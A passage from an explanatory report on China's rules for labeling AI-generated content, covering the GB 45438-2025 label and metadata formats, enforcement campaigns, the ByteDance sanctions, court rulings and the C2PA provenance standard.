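The main law behind the 2025 Measures is the Cybersecurity Law, which the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress amended in October 2025, with effect from 1 January 2026. A new Article 20 promises state support for AI research, better ethical norms and closer monitoring of risks. It doesn't mention labels, and Latham & Watkins' *China's Cybersecurity Law Amendments Increase Penalties, Broaden Extraterritorial Enforcement* (2026) notes that it gives companies no detailed obligations.

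The larger change is to the fines. Article 69 punishes network operators that fail to stop the spread of banned information. It now has three levels:

| Case | Fine for the company | Fine for those directly responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Basic violation | 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (optional) | None |
| Refusal to correct, or serious circumstances | 500,000 to 2 million yuan | 50,000 to 200,000 yuan |
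| Exceptionally severe impact or consequences | 2 million to 10 million yuan | 200,000 to 1 million yuan |

The top level is new, according to Jin Xin's report in the *People's Daily* (2026). At that level, the authorities must order a further measure, which can be as severe as closing the app or revoking the company's license.

Article 69 concerns information that laws or administrative regulations prohibit. The labeling duties are in departmental rules and the Measures, which rank lower, so the table does not list fines for missing labels. Wang's car video would hardly count as prohibited information. A fabricated disaster report might, but then a platform could face the fine for leaving it online even if it were correctly labeled.

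The amendments also raised the fines for neglecting security duties, in what is now Article 61. According to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026), the maximum rose from 100,000 to 2 million yuan for ordinary network operators and from 1 million to 10 million yuan for operators of critical infrastructure. The security duties include keeping network logs for at least six months, so a generator that kept no logs might face a fine under this article. But the article is about the security and running of networks, so it applies poorly to a missing label.

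Article 24 is more relevant because it requires network products and services to meet mandatory national standards, which include GB 45438-2025. But the matching penalty, in Article 62, applies to installing malicious programs, leaving security flaws unrepaired or ending security maintenance early. A missing label is none of these, unless a regulator treats it as a security flaw. The law thus seems to require labels without clearly setting a fine for omitting them.

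Regulators have still used the law in labeling cases. In April 2026 the CAC cited it, along with the Interim Measures and the 2025 Measures, against three ByteDance products, according to GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration has lawfully dealt with websites and platforms* (2026).

Authorities can waive the penalty for a minor violation that caused no harm and that the company promptly corrected, according to Latham & Watkins. This leniency comes from the Administrative Penalty Law, which the new Article 73 refers to. A missing label is often easy to fix with a software update, so many first cases could qualify.

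The Measures set no fine for a user who forgets to declare an AI video. The main risk is a penalty from the platform, unless the content itself breaks public order law or criminal law.

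## The format of the visible labels and the hidden metadata

The 2025 Measures specify where a label goes in each medium, but engineers also need the exact wording, the letter size and the layout of the hidden metadata. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity technology—Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), better known as GB 45438-2025, supplies most of these details, and TC260's practice guides cover the rest.

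### Visible labels by medium

A written label needs two parts. The first refers to AI, with either 人工智能 (artificial intelligence) or "AI". The second refers to how the content was made, with 生成 (generated), 合成 (synthesized) or both. A label can therefore be as short as "AI生成" (AI-generated), though the standard's sample pictures use the longer 人工智能生成合成. A label written only in English probably doesn't comply, because the standard lists only Chinese words for the second part.

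| Medium | Form | Position | Minimum size or duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Words, or a small corner mark containing "AI" | Start, end or a suitable point in the middle | None |
| Images | Words | Edge or corner | Letters 5% of the shortest side |
| Audio | Spoken words or a rhythm | Start, end or a suitable point in the middle | None |
| Video | Words | Edge or corner of the opening frames; more labels optional | Letters 5% of the shortest side, for 2 seconds |
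| Virtual scenes | Words | Edge or corner of the opening frame; more labels optional | Letters 5% of the shortest side |
| Screen around the content | Words that stay visible | Near the content, or at the top, bottom or background of the screen | None |

The letters in a label must be at least 5 percent as high as the shortest side of the picture or video. An upright phone video is usually 1,080 pixels wide and 1,920 pixels high, so its letters must be at least 54 pixels high. TC260's 2023 guide allowed letters 20 pixels high. The minimum is the same if the video is turned sideways, because the shortest side is still 1,080 pixels. For a picture with an irregular outline, such as a sticker, the company measures the shortest side of a rectangle drawn around it.

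Chinese characters are about as wide as they are high, so at the minimum size the eight-character label would take up about 432 pixels, or 40 percent of the upright video's width. "AI生成" takes up less than half as much, which gives companies a good reason to prefer it.

The standard is less exact about contrast. For text and on-screen notices, both the font and the color must be legible, but for images, video and virtual scenes it mentions only the font. It sets no minimum opacity. A label so faint that viewers miss it would not count as an explicit label, but it is harder to judge whether a semi-transparent one would.

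The label at the start of a video must stay on screen for at least two seconds at normal playback speed. It doesn't have to appear again, even in a ten-minute video, so someone who skips the opening has to rely on the notice around the player.

Spoken labels must be read at normal speed, which the standard puts at roughly 120 to 160 Chinese characters a minute. At that speed, the eight-character phrase takes three to four seconds.

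The alternative is a rhythm, which the Chinese text gives as "短长 短短" (short-long, a gap, then short-short). In Morse code, short-long is A and short-short is I. Geopolitechs' English translation of the standard has the four sounds in the right order but omits the gap, so a developer following it could produce the Morse letter L instead.

The standard doesn't specify the pitch or length of the sounds. If each short beep lasted a tenth of a second and the spacing followed Morse convention, the signal would last 1.1 seconds. Few people know Morse code, though, so only listeners who have learned the rhythm's meaning can recognize it as a warning.

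For voice assistants, automated customer service and navigation apps, which speak often and briefly, the standard treats the start and end of each exchange as the start and end of the audio. An app that puts its label at either point would seem to need one for every exchange, which makes the rhythm label more attractive than a spoken notice.

### The seven metadata fields

The hidden label is a line of text in the file's metadata, in a field whose name includes "AIGC". It looks like JSON, a common data format that pairs names with values. There are seven such pairs:

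| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| `Label` | 1, 2 or 3, for how certain it is that AI made the content |
| `ContentProducer` | Name or code of the generation service |
| `ProduceID` | The generation service's unique number for the item |
| `ReservedCode1` | Optional data with which the generation service protects the content and label |
| `ContentPropagator` | Name or code of the distribution platform |
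| `PropagateID` | The platform's unique number for the item |
| `ReservedCode2` | Optional data with which the platform protects the content and label |

A `Label` value of 1 means the content is AI-generated, 2 means it may be, and 3 means it is suspected to be. Platforms use the same three levels in their notices to viewers. Alibaba Cloud's *Add identifiers to AIGC videos*, a set of instructions for business customers, reserves 2 and 3 for distribution platforms. The standard has no such restriction, but it makes sense because a generation service should know that its own output came from AI.

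The hidden label has no value that means "made by a person". Software can't use a missing label to distinguish an ordinary photograph from an AI image that has lost its metadata.

The string also has no field for the user's prompt or the date, though the shorter format in the 2023 guide did include the date.

### What changes when a platform distributes the file

Suppose Company A's generator makes a video and gives it the number A1001. The service writes this string into the file:

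```
{"AIGC":{"Label":"1","ContentProducer":"CompanyA","ProduceID":"A1001","ReservedCode1":"","ContentPropagator":"CompanyA","PropagateID":"A1001","ReservedCode2":""}}
```

Company A appears twice, even though no platform has distributed the video yet. Under a note in the standard, the distribution fields match the production fields when the generation service first writes the label. The reserved fields are empty here because companies don't have to use them.

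A user then uploads the video to Platform B, which reads the string, assigns the post the number B2002 and updates the file:

```
{"AIGC":{"Label":"1","ContentProducer":"CompanyA","ProduceID":"A1001","ReservedCode1":"","ContentPropagator":"PlatformB","PropagateID":"B2002","ReservedCode2":""}}
```

Only `ContentPropagator` and `PropagateID` have changed. `ReservedCode2` would also change if Platform B added its own protection data. The other fields still identify the company that made the video and the number that company gave it.

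If someone downloads the video from Platform B and posts it on Platform C, Platform C replaces Platform B's name and number with its own. It can't add a second metadata label, because the standard allows only one of this kind in each file. The file then identifies only Company A and Platform C.

The one-label rule causes a different problem when a user makes content with two generators. A user might create a portrait with Company A's image generator and animate it with Company D's video generator. The video's label can name only one producer, and the standard has no rule for choosing between the two companies. Company D would presumably enter its own name, since its service made the video file, leaving Company A's part unrecorded.

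A similar gap arises when a platform receives an unlabeled file and a user declares it AI-generated. The platform can write a `Label` value of 2 and fill in its own name and number, but it may not know which company made the content. The standard's rules for the producer fields don't cover this case. Leaving those fields blank seems safest, because a guess could implicate the wrong company.

Field names must also be spelled exactly, because software searches for the exact name. The Geopolitechs translation has a stray space in `PropagateID`. Alibaba Cloud's table of fields misspells it as "PropatorID" and also misspells both reserved fields, although its sample strings are correct. A developer who copied the names from the translation or the table could produce a label that other companies' software can't fully read.

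### Codes for companies

The standard lets a company enter its name, but another rule requires field values to consist mainly of single-byte characters. These include Latin letters, digits and most punctuation but no Chinese characters, so Chinese names are awkward to enter. A code avoids this problem and also distinguishes companies with similar names.

TC260 wrote a separate practice guide for these codes. The committee opened its consultation on 23 January 2025, closed it on 5 February and adopted the guide on 14 March, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guidelines on coding rules*. Most of the two-week comment period fell within the Spring Festival holiday.

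Each code contains the company's Unified Social Credit Code, the 18-character number under which it is registered in China. Alibaba Cloud sets out the positions as follows:

| Position | Content |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Version of the coding rules, currently "00" |
| 3 | "1" for an organization, "2" for an individual |
| 4 | "1" if the organization uses its Unified Social Credit Code |
| 5–22 | The Unified Social Credit Code |
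| 23 | "1" for a generation service, "2" for a distribution platform |
| 24–27 | Number of the service or model |

The last five characters, starting at position 23, are an extension, which one of Alibaba Cloud's examples omits. A full code for a company's first image generator would begin with "0011", continue with the registration number and end with "10001". If the same company also ran a video platform, that platform's code would have a "2" instead of a "1" in position 23. A reader can therefore tell whether the company made or distributed the file, and possibly which of its models made it.

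Because the registration number is already unique to each company, TC260 doesn't need to assign providers new numbers, and an investigator can use it to look up the legal entity directly.

### How well the string resists forgery

Anyone with a metadata editor can write an AIGC string. The standard's only technical defense against false ones is the two optional reserved fields.

One example in Appendix F puts a string of 40 hexadecimal digits in `ReservedCode1`. The appendix describes it as the result of digitally signing the metadata with a hash algorithm. A hash algorithm turns data of any length into a short value, which changes if the data changes even slightly. A platform can recalculate the hash and check whether it still matches.

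But a plain hash doesn't prove who wrote the label. A forger who knows which data went into it can change the data and calculate a new hash. A digital signature prevents this because the signer uses a secret key that the forger doesn't have. The appendix's example is 160 bits long, the same length as a hash from the older SHA-1 algorithm and shorter than the usual digital signatures, so it looks more like a hash than a signature. The example is only for information, though, and companies can choose something stronger.

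Alibaba Cloud suggests a hash based on `ContentProducer` and `ProduceID`. Checking it would reveal if someone had changed the company's name without updating the hash. But a forger could simply copy the complete metadata string from an AI-generated image into a genuine news photograph. The company name, item number and hash would still match, because none of them depends on what is in the picture.

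To detect the copied string, the company would have to include the image data in the calculation. But if a platform compressed the image, the data would change and a genuine label would fail the check. Signing the whole string is also a problem, because Platform B has to overwrite two of its fields. Company A would need to sign only the parts that stay the same. Platform B would need to know which parts those were and how to get Company A's public key, which is paired with its secret key and lets others check its signatures.

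In August 2025 TC260 adopted a guide on protecting the metadata label, with implementation requirements and reference formats, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Cybersecurity Protection for AI-Generated Synthetic Content Identification Metadata*. The guide could give platforms a shared method, but it is not binding, so they still have to expect some labels to have no protection. C2PA, by contrast, makes signatures part of its provenance records.

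Copying sample code is another risk. Alibaba Cloud's table gives both reserved fields the hash of an empty input under MD5, another old hash algorithm. The value is obviously a placeholder, but if a developer left it in, the label would appear to be protected when it wasn't.

Even a strong signature can't stop someone from removing the metadata string. A screenshot can strip the metadata entirely, according to *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026), by a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab. The signature is then lost along with the label.

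### Watermarks as an optional second layer

A digital watermark could survive the loss of the metadata, but GB 45438-2025 makes it optional. China also has a recommended standard on implementing watermarks, GB/T 45909-2025.

Watermarks made with Alibaba Cloud's labeling tool can hold only 32, 40 or 64 bits, depending on which size the customer chooses. A 27-character provider code alone takes up 216 bits in ordinary text encoding, so the full metadata string would not fit. A company would instead hide a short number in the image and keep the rest of the record in a database.

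For images, customers also choose a watermark strength from 0 to 4. A higher setting makes the watermark harder to destroy but lowers picture quality. To extract the watermark, another platform would need suitable software and the bit length that the company used to embed it. The metadata string is much easier to share because anyone can read it with the published format.

GB 45438-2025 requires metadata for the invisible label, so a company that adds only a watermark has not complied. Alibaba Cloud's introduction gives the impression that a company can choose between the two.

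### The six guides of August 2025

The mandatory standard requires the string to be in the metadata but doesn't specify exactly where, and every file format stores metadata differently. TC260 addressed this gap in four of the six practice guides it adopted on 28 August 2025, one each for text, image, audio and video files. The other two cover protecting metadata and detecting AI content. An earlier guide on provider codes brings the total to seven.

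The final guides came out only four days before the rules took effect. Companies could read the drafts from 24 June, when TC260 opened a consultation that lasted until 6 July.

Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Identification Methods for AI-Generated Synthetic Image Content* describes the image guide in the most detail. The guide's main method uses XMP, an existing standard for metadata that works across many file types, with a set of field names registered under TC260's own label. The location depends on the format:

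- **JPEG:** the APP1 segment, a block near the start of the file that also commonly holds camera data
- **PNG:** an iTXt chunk, a block for international text
- **TIFF:** the tags in the file's first directory
- **GIF:** an application extension, a block reserved for software to add its own data

The guide also covers WebP and HEIF, the default format for iPhone photos, and includes Python sample code. Instead of XMP, companies can use the comment field in a photo's camera data or a simpler type of PNG text block. This helps companies whose software can't write XMP, but a platform that checks only the XMP location could miss a label that follows the guide.

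The instructions for embedding the metadata in different file formats are in the guides, although OCPL attributes them to the mandatory standard, GB 45438-2025. A company could therefore put a correct string in an unusual part of a file's metadata and still meet the standard, even if other companies' software failed to find it.

Alibaba Cloud tells customers to begin video metadata with "AIGC=" and warns that images need a different prefix. Its video sample also omits the outer braces in the standard's string. The seven fields are the same, but a program that reads both kinds of file may need to handle two layouts.

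A company can add a hidden label to a document's metadata, but a user who copies a paragraph from a chatbot into a message copies the words without the label.

The metadata string also appears in files outside Chinese platforms. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) tested output from ten popular AI tools in Europe and found an AIGC label with the value 1 in files from the video generators Kling and Happy Horse.

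The detection guide is meant for files that lack such a label. According to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 closed consultation on Guidelines for Detecting AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, the draft covered the design, development, use and testing of detectors for text, images, audio and video, partly to help platforms identify "suspected" AI content. OCPL calls the guide "notably vague".

Detectors have no common threshold for a `Label` value of 3, so one platform might use it when its detector is 60 percent confident and another only at 95 percent. The string has no field for the score or the detector's name, so a platform that receives the file can see that the content was suspected of being AI-generated but not how strong the evidence was.

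### Further guides planned in 2026

In a February 2026 article translated by Geopolitechs, Yu Yonghe of the CAC promised research on labeling guides for AI agents and digital virtual humans, as well as better methods for watermarking and detection. Yu also wanted platforms to be able to recognize one another's implicit labels more fully, which suggests that a common list of fields had not solved every compatibility problem.

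The current metadata string will be difficult to apply to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps. An agent might write a script with one company's model, make the pictures with another's and add a voice from a third, then save everything as one video. GB 45438-2025 provides a single `ContentProducer` field for all three companies.

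## Compliance and enforcement since September 2025

Most large platforms announced their new labeling functions between 29 August and 1 September 2025, the day the 2025 Measures took effect. SiliconANGLE's *China’s top social media platforms take steps to comply with new AI* (2025) describes several of these announcements. WeChat told creators that they "must voluntarily declare" AI-generated content. The Chinese word for "voluntarily" in the Measures (主动) means that users have to act on their own initiative, not that declaring is optional. WeChat also runs tools that look for undeclared AI content and label it. It reminded readers to use their own judgment about posts without a label, which implies that the tools will miss some AI content.

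Douyin asked users to label every AI-generated video and said it would check the metadata of undeclared uploads for their source. Weibo added tagging tools and a button for reporting unlabeled AI content. Article 6 of the Measures does not mention reports from viewers, so Weibo presumably treats a report as a reason to check the content for traces of AI. Xiaohongshu reserved the right to add visible and hidden labels to any AI content it detects. It also gave users a three-step guide to tagging their posts, according to Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025).

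Companies that develop AI generators also made changes. Tencent's chatbot Yuanbao began adding both kinds of label to the text, images and video it produces, and Tencent asked users not to remove them. Caixin Global lists DeepSeek among the companies that introduced measures such as watermarks, disclaimers and detection tools. Zhipu AI even added a disclaimer to text that users copy from its Qingyan chatbot. Article 4 seems to require this if read literally, as Zhipu evidently did. SenseTime, another AI developer, tagged its digital humans and gave business partners programming interfaces for adding labels to their own products.

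In the rules' first four months, generation services including Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen and Yiyan labeled more than 150 billion pieces of content, and the leading social media platforms put notices on more than 220 million items, Xinhua reported in February 2026. The first figure includes every chatbot answer, and most of those never leave the chat window, so the gap between the figures does not show that platforms missed nearly everything. The share of AI content on a platform that has a notice is unknown because nobody has published the total. The closest official number is for production. Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) reports that people made more than 2 billion AI audio and video clips in 2025, fourteen times as many as the year before.

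### Action over missing labels

On 25 November 2025, less than three months after the rules took effect, the CAC announced action against a group of mobile apps for labeling failures. *China TMT*, a newsletter from the law firm Bird & Bird, summarizes the violations. Some generation services had put no visible label on their content, or had left it off exported files. Others had not written the metadata label, or had put it in the wrong place. Some distribution platforms failed to read incoming metadata, put notices next to posts, or add their own entries to the file. Some gave users no way to declare AI content. The CAC summoned the operators, set deadlines for corrections and had apps removed from app stores.

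The complaint about misplaced metadata labels is surprising, because only TC260's non-binding guides specify exactly where the label goes in each file format. The apps may have put the label outside the metadata. If they had only departed from the guides, the CAC was treating the guides as binding.

The next large action was against users. In February 2026 the CAC announced penalties for 13,421 accounts and the removal of more than 543,000 items, according to TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI generated content* (2026). The content was on Weibo, Douyin, Kuaishou, Bilibili and WeChat, according to Li's *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin* (2026). Because the November action against apps came earlier, Li's description of this as the first major enforcement action disclosed since labels became mandatory is true only of actions against accounts.

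Even these February figures cover more than missing labels. The violations included invented stories, impersonation of public figures and fabricated incidents, which would have been unlawful even with a label. The CAC seems to have targeted unlabeled content that also deceived people, so someone who posted an unlabeled AI-generated landscape probably faced little risk of enforcement.

### The campaigns against AI misuse

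In April 2025, the CAC started a campaign against AI misuse as part of *Qinglang* (清朗, "clear and bright"), its series of periodic clean-ups. The Measures did not apply until months later, so the CAC initially had to rely on older rules such as the deep synthesis provisions. The first phase targeted inadequate labels, along with face-swapping and voice-cloning tools, according to MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative* (2025).

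Judging by local figures, labels seem to have been a small part of the work. Shanghai's cyberspace office concentrated on six types of violation, including apps that undress people in photographs, unauthorized cloning of faces and voices, and unregistered AI services. TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025) reports that the office had more than 820,000 posts removed by mid-June 2025. The national total for the phase was just over 960,000, so Shanghai accounted for most of it if both offices counted in the same way.

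The 2026 campaign also began in April and was due to last four months. Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) lists disinformation, harm to minors, distorted versions of literary classics and low-grade "digital swill" among its targets. The CAC's notice of 6 July 2026 on the first phase adds poor labeling, unregistered models, weak safety filters and data poisoning (planting false or harmful material where AI models will learn from it). The CAC gives totals for the phase but does not break them down by offense. The notice also says that Huawei's app store began a special review of generative AI apps' registration and labels, and that Jiangsu province opened a channel for people to report missing labels.

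The CAC's notice of 2 September 2026 gives the most often quoted figures: over 5.61 million items removed, 49,000 accounts penalized, and 2,400 websites and apps dealt with. The notice describes seven groups of cases, including fake disaster footage, celebrity impersonation, violent cartoons for children, and software that runs networks of fake accounts. None of these groups is about missing labels, though the CAC credits Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot with stricter labeling of their output.

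Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse, removes 5.6 million pieces of unlawful* (2026) presents these numbers as results of the whole campaign. They must cover only the second phase, because the first had already removed more than 6 million items. Together the two phases removed over 11.6 million.

A separate labeling effort for short videos covered more than AI. In May 2026 the CAC ordered six tags, one of them for AI content. From 14 June, platforms required anyone posting AI content to select that tag, according to 中金在线's commentary *AI内容强制标识管理，为技术创新划定红线* (2026). The CAC's notice of 10 July 2026 reports that in nearly two months platforms had removed some 241,000 videos and corrected or added labels about 1.275 million times. That is about five label changes for every removal, so platforms usually fixed the label and left the video up. All the cases in the notice involve staged stories,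 such as a single father delivering food with his child in tow or an appeal for donations for a seriously ill child, and the CAC does not mention AI in any of them.

Three other totals could be mistaken for counts of AI labeling violations. In May 2026 the CAC reported penalties for more than 98,000 "self-media" accounts, which are run by individuals and small outlets that publish news and comment. MLex's *China cites AI labeling violations in crackdown on 'self-media' accounts* (2026) lists the offenses as missing AI labels, missing sources and undisclosed fiction. Yicai Global (2026) gives figures for fake, misleading and hard-to-verify short videos. The broadcasting regulator's removals, reported in Caixin Global's *Tech Brief (April 9)* (2026), were of unauthorized AI versions of classic dramas and stories about revolutionary heroes, and labeling them would presumably not have prevented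 their removal.

| Period | Target | Result | About missing AI labels? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | AI misuse, first phase | 960,000 items, 3,700 accounts, 3,500 AI products | In part | MLex |
| Announced 14 November 2025 | AI impersonation of public figures in marketing | 8,700 items, 11,000 accounts | No | Bird & Bird |
| Reported 13 February 2026 | Unlabeled and deceptive AI content | 543,000 items, 13,421 accounts | Yes, with deception | TechNode |
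| January to March 2026 | AI-altered dramas and historical themes | Nearly 29,000 videos | No | Caixin Global |
| Reported 3 May 2026 | "Self-media" accounts | 98,000 accounts | In part | MLex |
| January to May 2026 | Misleading short videos | 520,000 videos, 68,000 accounts | Unclear | Yicai Global |
| April to July 2026 | AI misuse, first phase | 6 million items, 26,000 accounts, 14,000 AI products | In part | CAC |
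| May to July 2026 | Short-video tags | 241,000 videos, 21,000 accounts, 1.275 million labels fixed | In part | CAC |
| To 2 September 2026 | AI misuse, second phase | 5.61 million items, 49,000 accounts, 2,400 sites and apps | No case published | CAC |

The rows can't be added together because their periods overlap and one account may appear in several rows. Only the February 2026 row is mainly about missing AI labels.

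### The sanctions against ByteDance's apps

On 28 April 2026 the CAC announced that inspections had found labeling failures in three ByteDance products: Jianying, a video-editing app; Maoxiang, where users create and interact with AI characters; and Jimeng, which generates images and video. Jiang (2026), in *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps*, reports the CAC's statement using the English names CapCut, Catbox and Dreamina. Local cyberspace offices summoned the operators, ordered them to correct the problems, issued warnings and imposed "strict penalties on responsible personnel".

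The statement gave no details of the penalties, according to Reuters' *China’s cyberspace regulator warns ByteDance apps, website over AI-content labelling* (2026). Neither Jiang nor Reuters mentions a fine for ByteDance, and it is unclear whether the authorities punished the staff directly or left the company to discipline them. The CAC was also far less specific than it had been in November about what the apps got wrong. It found only that the products had not labeled AI content effectively, which could mean a missing on-screen notice, missing metadata or both.

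The case matters because ByteDance had promoted labeling early. In May 2023 its subsidiary Douyin published a watermark and metadata format and asked every maker of AI generators to label its output. Three years later the regulator penalized ByteDance's own generator for not doing so properly. A simple explanation is that Douyin, Jianying and Jimeng are separate products, and a rule written for one does not automatically apply to the others. A lack of know-how is unlikely, since the company clearly had engineers who could write a label into a file. Commercial reasons may also have played a part, since people who make videos for a living often prefer a picture without text in the corner, but there is no direct evidence of this.

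The CAC did not accuse Douyin itself of anything, so the case does not show that Douyin broke its own rules. But missing labels may have made it harder for Douyin to identify AI-generated clips. If Jianying or Jimeng left out the metadata label, Douyin, Kuaishou and Weibo would have no label to read in clips made with that app.

A warning and an order to fix the software are mild penalties for a company of ByteDance's size. The publicity may have hurt more, because the CAC named three well-known products and news outlets around the world reported it within hours. Experts had told Xinhua in February that the penalties for breaking the labeling rules needed to be clearer.

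### Evidence on how well the labels work

The official notices, and the news reports based on them, contain no independent measurement of how much AI content has a label, how often labels survive reposting or how often platforms' detectors are wrong. Companies and the state supplied the counts of labeled items but did not publish their methods. Rijsbosch and colleagues tested the output of AI tools in Europe, so their results do not show what happens to a label after someone posts the file on Weibo.

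The only figures on the effect of labels come from a team at Xi'an Jiaotong University, which found, according to Xinhua, that users' skepticism toward unfamiliar content had risen by nearly 40 percent since the rules took effect. Xinhua gives no sample size, survey question or starting level. Without a comparison group, it is also impossible to separate the effect of labels from that of other events in those months, including a surge in AI videos and constant news about scams. If people now doubt all unfamiliar content, they may also be doubting genuine footage, which the labels are not meant to cause.

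The same team reported that tracing responsibility for AI-generated fake news took 12 hours in one cross-border investigation, down from an average of 72. Faster tracing is plausible because the metadata identifies the company that made the file, but this is only one case and it may have been unusually successful.

Platforms corrected or added 1.275 million short-video labels in about two months. This gives only a rough idea of how often labels are wrong or missing, because the figure covers all six tags and the CAC did not publish the total number of videos checked.

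Within months, Xinhua reporters found sellers openly advertising label removal on shopping and social media sites, with prices from 9.9 yuan (about $1.40) for a basic tool to thousands of yuan for custom work. The Measures ban such services, so the open advertising suggests that the ban was not being fully enforced as of February 2026. Shen Yulin, deputy director of a provincial computing center in Gansu, told Xinhua that platforms apply different standards and differ in their ability to detect AI content. Content that one platform labels may therefore appear without a label on another.

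Labels can also fail to prevent deception when they stay in place. In October 2026 state television reported on a series of AI-generated digital humans, all named "Xiaohai", who appeared as poor, lonely young men, wept on camera about their childhoods and sold goods. Older viewers bought from them out of pity, and some took the train alone to visit. The accounts had labeled the videos as AI-generated, and some platforms had added a warning to viewers to judge carefully.

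Zhang Limei (2026), in the *Workers' Daily* commentary *标注“AI生成”为何依然拦不住虚假信息？*, argues that the label had become a kind of pass that made the fraud look compliant. The text was small, and the accounts' target viewers either did not notice it or did not know what "AI-generated" meant. The small text may be partly due to the standard, which sets a minimum text size for labels inside the picture but not for notices around it. Larger text would not help viewers who do not understand the term. Zhang wants platforms to check who is behind an account and whether its story is true. That is a much bigger job than checking for a label, but the CAC was already moving in this direction with a two-month campaign against false personas in short videos.

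A few striking cases cannot show how often labels fail, because news reports did not cover viewers who read the notice and scrolled on. But the Xiaohai case suggests that the Xi'an team's average, even if correct, could hide large differences between age groups.

### Labeling rules added in 2026

The broadcasting regulator's micro-drama rules of September 2026 may be stricter than the 2025 Measures. In its report on the rules, the news agency 香港中通社 mentioned no test of whether the content might confuse the public. If the rules have no such test, even an obviously artificial cartoon series needs a notice in each episode.

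Another set of rules, on AI services that imitate human personality and offer emotional interaction, took effect in July 2026, as 网信中国 announced in *《网络安全标识管理办法》《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法》7月起施行！* (2026). Mills reports in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (2026) that providers must tell users they are dealing with an AI and may not offer virtual intimate relationships to minors. The December 2025 draft was more specific about timing, and Bird & Bird reports that it called for a pop-up reminder at first use, at each new login and after two hours of continuous use.

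Unlike the labels on files, these reminders were meant to interrupt the conversation, because a person who has talked to a companion app every night for a month may have stopped noticing the words "AI-generated". The draft would also have banned services that simulate the relatives of elderly users. The Xiaohai case was similar, but Xiaohai appeared in posted videos, while the rules cover services that interact with people.

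### Labels in court

In March 2026 a Beijing court ruled against a user who had posted AI-generated videos about a deceased livestreaming host. The videos falsely claimed that the host had relied on pills and alcohol to work and had been under pressure to stream for 15 hours a day. The host's agency sued for damage to its reputation. China Daily's *Court holds users liable for generated content online* (2026) reports that the court noted the user had broken existing rules by neither labeling the videos as AI-generated nor citing sources. The court ordered an apology and compensation.

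The missing label helped the agency's case, but the user would probably have lost even with one. The court held that people must check whether AI-generated content is true before they publish it, and the presiding judge, Wu Jiao, said that AI was no excuse for avoiding responsibility for truth and legality. A small "AI-generated" label in the corner would have shown viewers how the user made the videos, but not that the claims about the agency were false.

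Courts in Nanjing and Hangzhou have taken the same view of publishers' responsibility, according to *AI生成内容免责牌失灵？多起判例锤定* (2026) by 购机甄选局, a technology account on the portal Sina. This is a weak source for a legal trend, but the position is consistent with both the March ruling and Douyin's 2023 rule that publishers are responsible for the consequences of AI content.

The ruling also gives the labeling duty some force against users, whom the Measures do not fine. A person harmed by an undeclared AI video can now point to the missing label as evidence of fault. This helps only victims who have a claim of their own. Wang Hao's imaginary Maybach damaged nobody's reputation, so a court would have had nothing to award.

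## How C2PA and other industry groups mark provenance

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes an open standard for recording where a file came from and how it has changed. These records are called Content Credentials. They can hold the history of any file, including an ordinary photograph, and a digital signature protects them. China's implicit label covers only AI content, and names the company that made it and the latest platform to carry it. Companies decide for themselves whether to use C2PA's standard.

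Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and the photo-authentication software company Truepic founded the coalition on 22 February 2021, according to C2PA's *News*. The coalition released the first full version of its standard in January 2022, more than fifteen months before Douyin published its own format. The current version, 2.4, covers images, audio, recorded and live video, PDFs and Office files.

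C2PA is a non-profit body hosted by the Linux Foundation. A steering committee governs it, and the Linux Foundation's charter for the project lets each steering member choose one participant. The committee had 11 members in September 2025, according to C2PA (2025). Google, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon had joined the committee in 2024. A technical working group, open to every member, writes the standard by consensus. C2PA reports more than 500 members and over 6,000 affiliates in *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026).

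### How a Content Credential works

Suppose an image generator that supports the standard makes a picture of a harbor.

1. The generator writes a set of statements about the picture. The minimum for an AI image, set out in C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026), is that the software created it, when it did so, the software's name, and a code for generative AI.
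2. It calculates a hash of the file and adds the hash to the record.
3. It signs the record with its secret key and attaches a certificate that links the key to the product.
4. It embeds the record in the image file. If the format has no room for a record, the generator can store it separately, for example online.

Organizations called certification authorities issue the certificates, which are the same type that websites use for secure connections. The generator can also get a time-stamp from an outside service to prove that the file and its record existed at that moment. Without a time-stamp, the record becomes invalid when the certificate expires.

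Anyone can then upload the picture to a free public website that recalculates the hash, checks the signature and looks up the certificate. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) describes three results. "Trusted" means the file and the record are intact and the signer is covered by C2PA's official trust list. "Valid" means both are intact but the signer may not be covered by the list. "No Content Credentials found" means the picture never had a record or has lost it.

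C2PA needs the trust list because the standard is free and anyone can write software that follows it. A forger could sign an AI image with a homemade certificate and describe it as a camera photograph. The hash and signature would match, so the record would be "valid" but not "trusted".

The list names the certification authorities that C2PA accepts. According to C2PA's *FAQs*, a company can get a certificate from one of them without joining the coalition, but its product must pass a conformance and security evaluation. The certificate records how strict that evaluation was. The authorities set their own fees.

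C2PA launched this conformance program on 4 June 2025. By 14 May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed. More than 120 other companies had expressed interest, and the program had a queue. Other products can still write Content Credentials, but C2PA warns that their records may not work with other software. Some older products have certificates from an interim trust list, which C2PA froze on 1 January 2026.

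C2PA acknowledges that provenance can show a file's origin and history, but not whether what it depicts is accurate. For example, if someone uses a certified camera to photograph a screen showing an AI-generated image, the camera will sign an accurate record of taking a photograph.

### Edits, and the IPTC's terms for AI content

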